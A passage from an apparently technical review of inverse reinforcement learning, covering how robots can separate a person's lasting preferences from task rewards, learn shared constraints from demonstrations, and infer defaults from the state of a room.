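In the most demanding test, the learner received a participant's first n sessions and predicted how long the next would last. The squared error fell as n grew, but by less each time. The learner was predicting behaviour it had not seen, but the robot itself ended sessions after ten minutes, which would make durations similar whatever the participants preferred. The paper reports no comparison with a simple alternative, such as the participant's average session length so far, so it's unclear how much the inferred preferences contributed.

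The second measure was convergence, measured as the distance between the estimate of θ at each iteration and the method's own final estimate. The estimate changed quickly at first and only slightly after the sixth iteration. These iterations are rounds of calculation on the same data, not additional sessions. The optimisation problem has a single best θ and k, so the calculation should settle even if participants had picked their exercises at random. The result therefore suggests that the method is fast, but not that it finds the right preferences.

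Woodworth and colleagues calculated how probable the participants' choices were under the inferred rewards, assuming soft optimality. The first iteration used a random policy. The score improved greatly after one more iteration and then more slowly. But they seem to have calculated it from the same choices they used to infer the rewards. If so, it measures only how well the model fits those choices, and a model with many weights can fit a few sessions well but predict the next one badly.

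None of these measures directly tests the separation of θ from k_iR_i. The probability of a choice depends only on the total reward, so moving part of θ into the task reward doesn't change that probability. The duration test comes closest when the next session has advice that the participant hasn't seen before. But the learner then has no data for estimating the new k_i, so it has to assume that the participant cares about this advice to the default degree, k₀. The study also doesn't compare this approach with learning a separate reward for each set of advice, or one reward for all of them. A few sessions without any advice would have tested the separation more directly, because only θ would have been left to explain what people did.

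The method produced an understandable description of at least one participant, who preferred to stand and liked exercises for the back. Woodworth and colleagues argue that such preferences help predict behaviour in new tasks. That is plausible, but a one-week study of four healthy young adults can't show whether it holds for the patients they have in mind, or whether a preference for standing would last a month.

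A test of a learned reward can still be strong without ground truth. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Nobody knows those travellers' true preferences, but with so many trips, researchers can check whether a learned reward leads to better recommendations.

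### People who are still learning

Participants had one orientation session before using the robot and the exercises on their own, so they were probably still finding out during the week which exercises they enjoyed. Slack variables can absorb occasional errors, but someone who is still learning makes errors that change over time. The model might count a participant's early attempts to try out an exercise as a lasting preference.

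Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study this problem in theory. Their observer watches someone who starts out behaving suboptimally and improves. They assume either that the person's average regret, the shortfall from the best fixed way of acting, vanishes over time or that the person approaches the soft-optimal policy. They prove that some methods of inferring preferences have guarantees in these settings and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Their model has a single underlying reward, so it doesn't cover a person who is learning while the tasks and their weights also change.

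The 2020 thesis reports the same four participants and no further trials. Woodworth suggests starting from the preferences of an average user and learning only how each person differs, which would require less data. The laboratory later moved on to robots that deliver memory training at home, where even the assumption of a constant θ is doubtful. In *Methods for Robot Behavior Adaptation for Cognitive Neurorehabilitation*, Kubota and Riek (2021) note that the preferences, abilities and moods of people with dementia may change quickly during training, and they call adapting a robot to its user's preferences an open challenge.

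## What if the task rewards are unknown as well?

Woodworth and colleagues' robot had to be given each task's reward, but not how much the person cares about it. Without those task rewards, a learner can at best infer the person's total reward in each task it observes. The totals alone don't determine how to divide them into a part shared across tasks and a part specific to each task.

Suppose a household robot watches somebody cook and tidy up. It infers, exactly and correctly, that a minute of noise has a total weight of −5 while the person cooks and −7 while they tidy. The person's general dislike of noise could be −5, with tidying making noise worse by 2. It could be −7, with cooking making noise more bearable by 2. It could also be −6, or 0, or 100. More tasks don't help, because adding any list of numbers v to θ and subtracting it from every task reward leaves all the totals as they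 were:

Y_i = θ + R_i = (θ + v) + (R_i − v).

The data do settle the differences between tasks. Noise is worse by 2 during tidying than during cooking, however the learner splits the totals.

The split makes no difference while the robot only predicts how the person cooks and tidies. But suppose the owner asks it to vacuum and sets a task reward of 6 for each noisy minute. The robot adds its estimate of θ to this reward, so it vacuums if the estimate is −5 but not if it is −7.

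Something other than the data has to decide, and different rules give different answers:

| Rule for splitting the totals | Shared part | Cooking | Tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the squares of the task parts as small as possible | −6 | 1 | −1 |
| Make the squares of all three parts as small as possible | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| Treat cooking as neutral about noise | −5 | 0 | −2 |
| Assume that the tasks share nothing | 0 | −5 | −7 |

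Each rule is an assumption about people. The one in the first row always picks the average of the totals, and

average of the Y_i = θ + average of the R_i.

So it finds the person's intrinsic preferences only if the rewards of the observed tasks average to zero for every feature. The learner can't check this with more data, because it never sees θ or R_i separately.

### A prior over related tasks

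In Bayesian statistics, assumptions of this kind take the form of a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the learner believes before it sees any data. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, use a prior with several levels:

(ψ, ξ) ~ η,  ρ_m ~ ψ,  π_m ~ ξ(· | ρ_m).

The symbol ~ means "is drawn from". The designer chooses η, which gives rise to ψ, a distribution of rewards across tasks, and ξ, which describes how people turn a reward into behaviour. Each task m has its own total reward ρ_m, drawn from ψ, and the person follows a policy π_m that depends on that reward. The learner observes only the demonstrations and infers ρ_m and ψ from them.

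A version with normal distributions shows what such a prior does to the noise example. Suppose the designer expects θ to lie around 0 with standard deviation σ, and each task's total to lie around θ with standard deviation τ. After n tasks with an average total of ȳ, the best estimate of θ is

n × ȳ / (n + τ²/σ²).

If σ and τ are equal, the two household tasks give an estimate of −12/3 = −4, as in the second row of the table. Twenty tasks with the same average of −6 would give −120/21, or about −5.7. The designer's initial guess that θ is near 0 therefore matters less as tasks accumulate. The estimate still depends on the assumption that task rewards cancel out, however, because more tasks only bring it closer to the average total.

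The structure comes from the priors, whose form, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf write, captures "our biases about the relatedness of different tasks or expert policies". For the rewards, they use a Dirichlet distribution, which draws lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. This fixes the scale but rules out negative rewards. For the behaviour, they use soft optimality, but they also offer an alternative they find more natural, a prior on how far the demonstrated policy falls short of the best one.

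In their main comparison, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf used small random environments as tasks. Each task came with one 50-step demonstration by a simulated, soft-optimal person, and they averaged the losses over 100 runs. With 20 tasks, a flat version of the model, which assumes one reward for all demonstrations, found better policies than the demonstrator's, and the multilevel version did clearly better than the flat one. The multilevel version's advantage grew as they added tasks, while the flat version slowly got worse because no single reward fitted all the demonstrations. They drew the task rewards from the same kind of multilevel distribution that the learner assumed, so the test shows that the method works when its assumption holds, but not whether people's tasks are related in that way.

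The model's formulas are the same whether the demonstrations come from one person doing different tasks or from different people doing the same task. One person's demonstrations plausibly share that person's intrinsic preferences, while demonstrations from several people share the task's goal and differ in the people's preferences. The designer therefore has to know who did which task to tell these cases apart.

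Other Bayesian methods sort demonstrations into clusters and give each cluster its own reward. In the noise example, −5 and −7 could then be two rewards with no shared part. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reviews these methods and notes that most handle only discrete states. One application grouped students by their behaviour using 17 discrete features. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) also takes a Bayesian approach, using a sampling method that runs in parallel.

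### A baseline with small deviations

The closest relative of the sum θ + R comes from Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*. They assume that a person has an inherent reward r_b for each state and changes it as little as possible to suit the task. For example, the cost of holding a certain pose hardly changes, but the direction in which somebody wants to lean does. The learner chooses r_b and one total reward r_i per task to minimise

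the sum over tasks of [ L_i(demonstrations, r_i) + D(r_i, r_b) ].

L_i is small when r_i explains the behaviour in task i well, and D is small when r_i stays close to the baseline. (The formula printed for the prior lacks a minus sign. As it stands, it makes large changes to the baseline more probable than small ones, the opposite of what the text describes.)

The choice of D determines the baseline. Li and Burdick tried four versions, and the best on average was the *Huber loss*, which equals ½x² for a difference x of up to 1 and |x| − ½ for larger ones. It penalises a few large differences less than a squared loss would. Suppose crossing a patch of ground has a reward of −1, and in one of ten tasks that patch is also the goal, which adds 10. The total reward is then −1 in nine tasks and 9 in the other. A squared loss puts the baseline at the average, 0, as if crossing the patch had no penalty.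 The Huber loss puts it at about −0.89. The Huber loss works well here because each task changes the reward of only a few states, which is what Li and Burdick assume about people.

The method was tested on ten simulated hilly terrains. Each task had a different goal, and the learner saw at most ten paths per task. Sharing a baseline significantly improved the correlation between the learned and true rewards. Basing D on standard deviation worked about as well as basing it on squared differences, but basing it on entropy worked very badly. A badly chosen prior can therefore make the learner do worse, even when the tasks share a baseline.

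Li and Burdick also applied the method to six patients with spinal cord injuries, who sat on a force sensor and leaned in the directions a physician called out. The correlation between the recovered reward and the ideal reward for each direction ranged from about −0.39 to 0.50. They took these correlations to measure how well each patient could follow each instruction. They had no independent record of the patients' inherent rewards, so they could not check the baseline.

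### A shared basis

A baseline adds the same thing to every task. Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018), in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let tasks share ingredients in different amounts. They write the reward weights of task t as

Y_t = L s_t,

where each column of the table L is a reusable piece of reward and the list s_t specifies how much of each piece the task uses. Their algorithm, ELIRL, minimises

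the average over tasks of [ −log P(demonstrations | L s_t) + a × |s_t|₁ ] + b × |L|².

Here |s_t|₁ is the sum of the absolute values in s_t, and |L|² is the sum of the squared entries of L. The term with a pushes most coefficients to zero, so each task uses only a few pieces. The term with b keeps the pieces small. "Lifelong" means tasks arrive one after another. The learner fits s_t for the newest task, updates L, and doesn't have to retrain on old tasks.

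The sum θ + R is a special case in which one column of L is θ and has a coefficient of 1 in every task. ELIRL doesn't require any column to have the same coefficient across tasks. For any invertible table A, L s_t = (LA)(A⁻¹s_t), so many sets of pieces produce the same rewards, and the penalties determine which set is learned. The penalty on coefficients even discourages a constant θ, because each task adds θ's coefficient to the penalty again. Mendez and colleagues motivate the method with the remark that breaking a wine glass is always undesirable, but their model can give the wine glass a different coefficient in every task, or none.

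The ELIRL experiments used two sets of 100 simulated tasks. In Objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid, coloured objects add to or subtract from the reward of the squares around them, and each task assigns new values to two to four of the colours. In Highway, 100 drivers each prefer the left or right lane and one of two speeds. After enough tasks, ELIRL recovered rewards more accurately than the single-task method it builds on. When it also refitted the coefficients of old tasks, it did better than a single-task method based on Gaussian processes. ELIRL took 17 seconds to learn a task in Objectworld and 21 in Highway, compared with 1,008 and 392 seconds for the Gaussian process method.

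The contents of L are more informative than the speed. In Objectworld, the learned columns of L covered the areas around particular colours, and the coefficients expressed whether a colour was good or bad. In Highway, Mendez and colleagues expected the columns to represent lanes and speeds, and the coefficients to represent each driver's preferences. L, which all 100 tasks share, is therefore a vocabulary for describing preferences, while the preferences themselves are in the coefficients, which are labelled task-specific in ELIRL.

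Later work keeps the vocabulary but learns it differently. In *Basis for Intentions* (2022), the learner practises many tasks by reinforcement learning before it observes anyone, then describes each person with a short preference vector. The most recent successor, the low-rank method of Tran and colleagues, pools several agents' behaviour. With 128 agents and 500 observed decisions from each, they measured how well the learned rewards correlated with the true ones in states that an agent had never visited but others had. The correlations were 0.88 in a driving simulator, 0.53 in a maze of rooms and 0.78 in a simulated recommender system, compared with 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18 when each agent's reward was learned separately. All the data were synthetic, and the method needs a shared assumption about the average reward in each state, much like that of Hao and colleagues.

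### A learned starting point

*Meta-learning* uses many old tasks to make a learner quick at new ones. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to a neural network that computes rewards from images. They look for a starting point w for the network's parameters. Given a few demonstrations of a task, the learner moves from w in the direction that reduces its error L_train on them:

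φ = w − α × (gradient of L_train at w).

Here α is the step size. During training, Xu and colleagues choose w so that the adapted parameters φ explain other demonstrations of the same task, on average over the training tasks. For simple models, this amounts to using a normal prior centred on w, but they call the comparison a coarse approximation for deep networks.

It is tempting to read w as the person's intrinsic preferences. Xu and colleagues themselves mention behaviour that people always want from a robot at home, such as keeping a reasonable distance from them. But w depends on how quickly the learner can correct itself as well as on what the person wants. In the noise example, suppose one step removes 90% of the error for cooking and 50% for tidying. The best starting point then minimises

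(0.1 × (w + 5))² + (0.5 × (w + 7))²,

which gives about −6.9. It lies close to tidying's total because the learner is slow to learn tidying, and the person's general dislike of noise doesn't enter the calculation.

Xu and colleagues tested the method in simulated houses. The robot had to reach an object or a room, or pick something up and carry it elsewhere. Of 1,413 tasks, 1,004 served for training. The learner then received five demonstrations of each new task:

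| Reward the robot used | Success, new tasks in familiar houses | Success, unseen houses |
|---|---|---|
| The starting point alone, before any demonstration | 20.7% | 25.3% |
| Average training on all tasks, then adaptation | 60.8% | 73.3% |
| A fresh start for every task | 65.4% | 76.5% |
| The learned starting point, then adaptation | 77.3% | 82.6% |

The starting point helped only when it was trained further. When it was used as the reward without further training, the robot failed three of every four tasks in unseen houses. Training the network to do as well as possible on all tasks at once, which is closer to learning a shared reward, made the robot perform worse than if it had ignored the old tasks.

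### A context variable

In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) have the learner infer a short code m for the task from a single demonstration, then compute the reward f(s, a, m) for each state s and action a. The training demonstrations have no task labels. To stop the network from ignoring m, they also reward it for producing behaviour from which m can be recovered.

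In Yu and colleagues' maze test, the learner watched one demonstration of a path to a new goal. Then the barrier moved, so copying the path no longer worked. Scores were negative, and paths that stayed nearer the goal scored closer to zero. The expert scored −5.37 and a robot trained on the inferred reward scored −9.04. Ordinary adversarial IRL, which learned one reward from all the demonstrations, scored −29.07, no better than copying. Yu and colleagues explain that it learned an "average" reward. If each task rewards closeness to a different goal, the average reward is highest somewhere among the goals, where the person may never have wanted to go.

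The network f has no separate shared part. One could split it into g(s, a) + h(s, a, m), but any function of s and a can move from g to h without changing f, which is the same ambiguity as in the noise example. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends the approach to large populations, where a person's reward also depends on what everyone else does, and still infers the code without task labels. *Generalize and Guide* (2026) does decompose the reward, but to learn one target task from few demonstrations rather than to adapt to a range of tasks.

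### Common to the tasks or important to the person?

All these methods look for what the observed tasks have in common. That should include the person's intrinsic preferences, but it also includes anything else the tasks share. For example, if a learner averaged the penalties per minute from the coffee and medicine runs, it would infer a general dislike of walking that the person doesn't have and would cross the flower bed on the errand with the cake.

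The problem is harder to notice when all the tasks are alike in some respect. Suppose a robot watches somebody do 20 household tasks indoors. The person could go outside but never does, because everything they need is in the house. In each task, the robot infers a total weight of 4 for being indoors. The person actually has no general preference for being indoors or outdoors, and each task rewards being indoors because the work is there, so θ is 0 and every R_i is 4. But the totals would be the same for someone who prefers being indoors, with a θ of 4, doing tasks that don't reward it, with every R_i at 0.

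Both the multilevel prior and the baseline method favour the explanation that the person is a homebody, because a shared weight of 4 needs no deviations, while a weight of 0 needs 20 of the same size. More indoor tasks only make the learner more confident. The learner is right to expect the next household task to take place indoors, but wrong to conclude that the person wants to stay in. If the owner then asks the robot to water the garden, with a task reward of 3 for every minute outside, the robot stays in the house because 3 is less than the weight of 4 it has inferred for being indoors.

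One outdoor demonstration does little to correct this. If the person posts a letter and the total weight for being indoors is 0 on that errand, the average falls from 4 to 3.8. With the Huber loss, the baseline falls only to 3.95, because a single large difference has little influence on it and is attributed to the task. This helped on the hilly terrain, where the unusual total came from a goal, but here the 20 ordinary totals come from goals and the unusual one is the only evidence about the person. ELIRL is less affected because its coefficient for being indoors can drop to zero on the new errand, but it first needs a demonstration of that errand.

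The indoor tasks also leave out things the person does value. Somebody who would never step on a flower bed has no chance to show it in the kitchen. The total rewards in the house are the same whether the penalty for stepping on the bed is 0, 7 or 4,000, so a learner that penalises large weights will set it to 0. The robot would then treat a strong concern as indifference. Tran and colleagues show that if the tasks that visit a state don't vary in some direction of preference, an error in that direction doesn't affect how well the learner fits the behaviour, so the training data can't reveal it. They confirmed this by deleting observations from the tasks most informative about one direction. The learner's error in that direction grew much more than when they deleted equally many observations without regard to direction.

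Pooling can help if other people in the data work outdoors and this person's preferences are a mixture of the same pieces as theirs. With data from only one person, the learner needs either more varied tasks or some information about what the tasks reward. If it were told that each household task gives a reward of 4 for being where the work is, it could subtract that and find a θ of 0 from the first task onwards.

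### When a shared starting point is still useful

A wrong split does no harm if the learner never uses the shared part by itself. Often the aim is just to learn the total reward of a new task from a few demonstrations. For this, the learner needs to know which total rewards are likely, and it can learn that from past tasks.

Suppose the total weights on noise in past tasks lie around −6 with a standard deviation of 1. One demonstration of a new task gives an estimate of −9, but estimates from single demonstrations have a standard deviation of 2. Weighting the two by their precision gives −6.6, which is a better guess than −9 if the new task resembles the old ones. Xu and colleagues explicitly assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. In their second test, with a simple game map and randomly chosen goals and obstacles, learning from scratch matched their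 method once the learner had 20 or more demonstrations.

If the new task is unlike the others, the starting point slows the learner down. Suppose the person is now working beside a sleeping baby, and noise has a weight of −20. One demonstration that implies a weight of exactly −20 moves the estimate only to −8.8. After 20 such demonstrations, it is −17.7. The estimate eventually approaches −20 because each demonstration is evidence about the total reward, so it corrects the starting point whatever caused the error.

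A robot that must act on a new request without a demonstration gets no such correction. It must add its shared part to whatever reward the owner has set, and it may stay indoors when the garden needs water.

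## Can the fixed part be a set of constraints or defaults?

A learner may not need a number for everything a person cares about. The part that carries over between tasks could be a list of *constraints*, things the person never does whatever the task, or of *defaults*, things to leave as they are unless the task calls for a change. The task then supplies only the goal. If someone never tramples flower beds, a robot can predict that they won't do it to catch a train, even if it doesn't know how much they want to catch it.

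### A rule as an unlimited penalty

In a *constrained decision problem*, the learner maximises the task reward but may spend only a limited share of its time in forbidden states:

maximise R · η, subject to C · η ≤ δ.

C is a list with a 1 for each forbidden state and a 0 for every other state, so C · η is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in forbidden states. A rule limits this share to at most δ, and it is a *hard* rule if δ = 0.

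A common way to solve such a problem is to put a penalty p on forbidden states and maximise (R − pC) · η. The learner starts with p = 0 and makes a plan. It raises p if the plan exceeds the limit, lowers p if the plan is below the limit, and then plans again. For any fixed p, the objective is the same sum as before, with θ* = −pC.

But the right penalty depends on the task. To keep a walker off the flower bed, the penalty for crossing must be just over 3 on the coffee run and just over 15 on the medicine run. If the detour took an hour at 5 per minute, it would have to be over 300. No finite penalty works for every possible errand, so a hard rule behaves like an infinite one. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) writes it that way, with an infinite penalty for every unsafe state. Amin and colleagues' model bounds θ*, which excludes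 infinite penalties, but a penalty larger than anything a task can offer has the same effect.

The rule "never cross the bed" fits the coffee run. On the medicine run, the person crosses, but a learner that obeys the rule goes round and leaves them 8 worse off. If the learner sees the medicine run first, the crossing refutes the rule. The learner is then left with only the task reward, so it crosses the bed even for coffee.

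### Inferring a rule from what somebody passes up

If a person keeps avoiding an option that the task rewards, there may be a rule against it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turns this idea into a calculation, assuming that the learner knows the task reward and that the person is softly optimal.

Suppose a rule would forbid paths that an unconstrained person takes with total probability q. The remaining paths then share all the probability, so each becomes 1/(1 − q) times as likely. If N demonstrations all respect the rule, adding it makes the whole set of demonstrations

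1/(1 − q)^N

times as likely. The best rule is therefore the one that removes the most probability without excluding anything the person did.

On the coffee run, a person who cared only about time would cross the bed on 68% of trips (with λ = 4, as before). Five detours in a row are nearly 300 times as likely under the rule "never cross" as they are for such a person. The true penalty of 7 also explains the detours fairly well, giving them a probability of 21%. But the rule gives them a probability of 100%, so a learner that maximises likelihood chooses the rule until the first crossing, which disproves it.

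The same reasoning goes wrong if the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions. It then forbids everything the person didn't do, because that makes the demonstrations as likely as possible. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a trade-off between likelihood and the size of the constraint set, controlled by a number the designer chooses. Scobee and Sastry's learner adds one rule at a time, each forbidding a single state, action or feature. It picks the rule that removes the most remaining probability, and stops when another rule would hardly bring the predicted paths closer to the observed ones. Scobee and Sastry prove that this greedy method removes at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

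The test used a 9-by-9 grid and 100 simulated demonstrations. The learner found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and a forbidden state. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because someone heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very permissive stopping rule, it reproduced the observed paths closely but inferred many constraints that didn't exist.

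In a second test, 16 volunteers walked round an obstacle on the floor. The learner had already inferred a task reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, so it could attribute any change in their paths to a new constraint. The learner found the obstacle, though not every square of it, and wrongly marked three other squares as forbidden. This is a neat way to obtain a task reward, but it requires observing people without the constraint, which isn't possible when they already have the preference, such as caring about flower beds.

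The problem is harder when the task reward is unknown. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. For example, someone who goes round the bed may be obeying a rule or may enjoy the longer path.

### Why several tasks make the learner less cautious

A person doing one task visits only a small part of their environment. If a learner sees somebody walk from the kitchen to the front door every day, it may conclude that the garden, cellar and stairs are forbidden. This does no harm while the task stays the same, but if the new task is to fetch something from the cellar, the learner won't go there.

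Demonstrations of other tasks remove such false rules, because a person who goes down to the cellar for potatoes shows that going there is allowed. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) looks for constraints that several tasks share. Its method samples paths that would score better on the task than the path the person took. Each of these must break a rule somewhere, so the method looks for a set of forbidden places that every better path enters and no demonstrated path does.

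Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, developed a version that works with neural networks. Their example is a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The learner knows each task reward and repeats two steps:

1. For each task, it finds a policy that maximises the reward under the current constraint.
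2. It looks for a new constraint that penalises its own policies as much as possible relative to the person's, averaged over all tasks. The new constraint must allow what the person did in every task.

The constraint C is the same for all tasks, but each task has its own penalty p for violating it. The learner therefore carries over what is forbidden from one task to the next, but doesn't need to carry over how heavily violations are penalized.

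The main test was a maze with ten goals and two starting positions for each. The simulated robot could pass through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. The learner inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks when it saw demonstrations for only one goal. Learning a separate constraint for each goal and averaging the ten also failed, presumably because the other nine constraints would block a corridor that only one task uses. The learner approximately recovered the maze when it learned from all ten tasks together. After a single round, its policies matched the expert's in both reward and violations.

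A narrow set of candidate constraints also helps. For a simulated robot with a speed limit of 0.75, Kim and colleagues let the learner consider only limits on speed, and after ten rounds its estimate of the limit was off by 0.006. When they added noise to the expert's actions, the learner no longer found the exact limit, but it still earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe.

It takes much more to be sure of the whole constraint. Kim and colleagues' theoretical condition requires as many distinct demonstrated policies as there are state-action pairs, none of them a mixture of the others. In each task, the person must also have something to gain from breaking the rule. A 10-by-10 grid with four moves would need 400 such tasks. They consider this goal too demanding, since a robot needs to know the rules only where its tasks are likely to take it.

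If new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, far fewer tasks may be enough to prevent excessive caution. Suppose a candidate constraint wrongly forbids what the person does in more than 10% of tasks. The chance that it survives n random tasks is at most 0.9ⁿ. With a million candidates, 160 tasks are enough to eliminate every such constraint with 95% confidence. Kim and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for safety, but it covers only the average over tasks, so a robot could satisfy it and still cause serious harm in a rare task.

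Kim and colleagues also discuss an alternative that David Lindner and others proposed in 2023, which doesn't need the task rewards. If several demonstrated policies all keep C · η within the limit, any mixture of them does too. A learner that only mixes these policies is therefore safe without knowing C, but it can do very little that the person hasn't already shown it.

### Rules that depend on the brakes

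A learned rule may also forbid more than what the person wants to avoid. Suppose a careful cyclist rides at 5 metres per second and needs 2.5 metres to stop. The cyclist is never 2 metres from the flower bed and heading for it at that speed, because it would then be too late to brake. The cyclist avoids this state as strictly as the bed itself, so a learner can't infer which of the two the cyclist actually wants to avoid.

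Qadri and colleagues prove that an idealised learner recovers the set of states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the smaller set where something has already gone wrong. Control engineers call the larger set a *backward reachable tube*. The best behaviour is the same whichever set is forbidden, so safe demonstrations alone can't distinguish them.

This matters when the learner passes the rule to a different machine. A robot with better brakes will avoid states that are safe for it. A robot with weaker brakes may be unable to stop by the time it reaches the forbidden zone, so it has to plan using its own stopping distance. The larger zone is useful in a *safety filter*, a program that overrides a controller just before it does something unsafe. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the multi-task method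 to train such filters.

Other recent work tries to reduce the data that constraint inference requires. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) lets the learner choose which demonstrations would be most informative. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) compares two older families of methods. The first uses the fact that a constraint affects an optimal path only where the path touches the edge of the permitted region. A single path along that edge can therefore reveal a lot, but these methods usually require the exact dynamics and the general form of the constraint. The second family works with neural networks and unknown dynamics, but it usually learns by trial and error, which may mean breaking the constraint to find it, or it needs recordings of behaviour that may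 be unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues combine the two. Their learner uses safe demonstrations to model how the robot moves, then generates small variations on them that would have earned more reward. It treats these variations as probably forbidden, since the expert didn't choose them. In simulated robot-control tasks, they report better safety with less data than earlier methods that learn from recordings. The method still relies on the demonstrator being nearly optimal. If the demonstrator overlooked a better route, the learner may wrongly treat that route as forbidden.

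### Reading defaults from a room

A robot can learn something about people's preferences before it sees them do anything. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a carpet that lies on one of two routes to a goal. If nobody has walked on the carpet, people must have been avoiding it. An intact flower bed beside a worn path is similar evidence. A few footprints in the bed would show that somebody sometimes crosses it.

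Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, developed a method for this. In their main example, a woman called Alice asks a robot to go to a door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot considers what Alice might have done before it arrived. For each possible reward θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have led to the room it sees:

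P(room | θ) = the sum of P(past | θ) over all pasts that end in this room.

It then chooses the θ that makes the room most probable, with a prior that favours small weights.

Suppose that someone who didn't care about the vase would have a 1 in 2 chance of breaking it each time they walked across the room. The vase would then have a 1 in 32 chance of surviving five walks. A careful owner would never break it, so an intact vase after five walks is 32 times as likely if the owner is careful. But if the owner had no reason to walk near the vase, it would be intact either way, and the robot would learn nothing about whether the owner cares about it.

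Shah and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds that they designed to show what it can and can't do. They compared it with two *impact penalties*. These are also the same for every task, but researchers design them by hand, and they penalise even changes that people want. One penalises any change in the room's features, and the other penalises making states harder to reach.

| Test | Task reward alone | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inferred from the room |
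|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shortest route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to pick, but no task reward | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Toy train that needs a battery, which the task reward omits | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The penalty for any change made the robot break the train, because a broken train stays where it is. In the battery test, both penalties discouraged the robot from using up a battery, even though Alice wanted the train to keep running. Shah and colleagues' method failed in the last test because Alice could not have broken the vase on her route. It succeeded when the robot was unsure where Alice had started, since she would have passed the vase from some starting points.

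The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it overestimates this, it still tends to learn what to avoid, but it may underestimate how much she wants certain things done. Two apples in the basket suggest some interest in apples if she has been acting for a few minutes, but very little if she has been acting all day.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated robots with continuous movements. Because the robot can't list every possible past, a neural network learns to simulate backwards in time from the observed state. From a single snapshot of a running robot, the method achieved about 35% of the expert's reward for running forwards and 43% for running backwards. Rewarding similarity to the snapshot did better, with 49% and 93%. Simulating the past did help with balancing on one leg, a harder skill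 that the simpler method couldn't reproduce. These experiments tested whether a robot can copy a skill, so they are only weak evidence on whether it can combine learned defaults with a new task.

### Combining defaults with an instruction

Shah and colleagues combine the reward inferred from the room with the one Alice specifies:

θ_final = θ_Alice + w × θ_spec.

The weight w (which they call λ) determines how much her instruction counts compared with the state in which she left the room. They could tune it for each method in the comparison because they knew the true reward in the experiments and could measure how much of it the robot earned. In somebody's home, that measurement wouldn't be available for tuning w.

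A single weight w may also fail in some cases. Suppose Alice asks the robot to move an armchair, with a task reward of 3. The armchair has stood in the same place for years, and the robot has inferred a weight of 4 for leaving it there. Another instruction, also with a reward of 3, would require breaking a vase, which has an inferred penalty of 5. The robot moves the armchair and spares the vase only if w is between 1.33 and 1.67. If the inferred weight for the armchair were 6, no value of w would work.

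They also tried putting the instruction into the prior, so that the robot starts from θ_spec and adjusts it to fit the room. The results were very similar, though there was some evidence that the sum was slightly more robust. Neither method removes the conflict, because Alice usually gives an instruction when she wants something changed, while θ_Alice mostly rewards leaving things as they are.

Part of the problem is that θ_Alice mixes Alice's general preferences with whatever she was doing before the robot arrived. In the apple test, the robot continued her harvest without being asked. In the battery test, it couldn't tell whether she wanted the train to run or disliked having batteries, so it inferred both. Shah and colleagues suggest splitting θ_Alice into her own task and a *frame* of conditions, such as "don't break vases", that hold whatever she is doing. The robot would then add only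 the frame to its instruction. It could find the frame by comparing one person's behavior across different goals, or the behavior of several people with different goals. This is the same split as the one between θ* and R, and the paper leaves it for future work.

Some rooms would mislead the robot even then. Lindner and colleagues mention an owner who is too busy to tidy up, so the mess reflects his lack of time more than what he wants. In a shared home, the state of the room is a compromise between several people, but the method treats it as one person's choice.

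### When is a rule better than a penalty?

A default learned this way is still a finite penalty, so a large enough task reward overrides it. A hard rule holds however large the task reward is, even if the designer has set it too high. Whether a hard rule is worth the lost flexibility depends on how bad the harm could be and how much task performance must be given up to avoid it.

Suppose a learner has seen only coffee runs and now faces a detour with a penalty of 15. It can follow the rule "never cross the bed" or assume that crossing has a penalty of 7. If the true penalty is 7, following the rule leaves the person 8 worse off. If it is 4,000, perhaps because the bed belongs to a botanical garden, a learner that assumes 7 will cross and leave the person 3,985 worse off. The rule is the better choice if the probability that the penalty is 4,000 is above about 1 in 500. If the detour had a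 penalty of 2,000, that probability would have to be above about one half. Rules therefore work best for serious harms that can be avoided with a small penalty.

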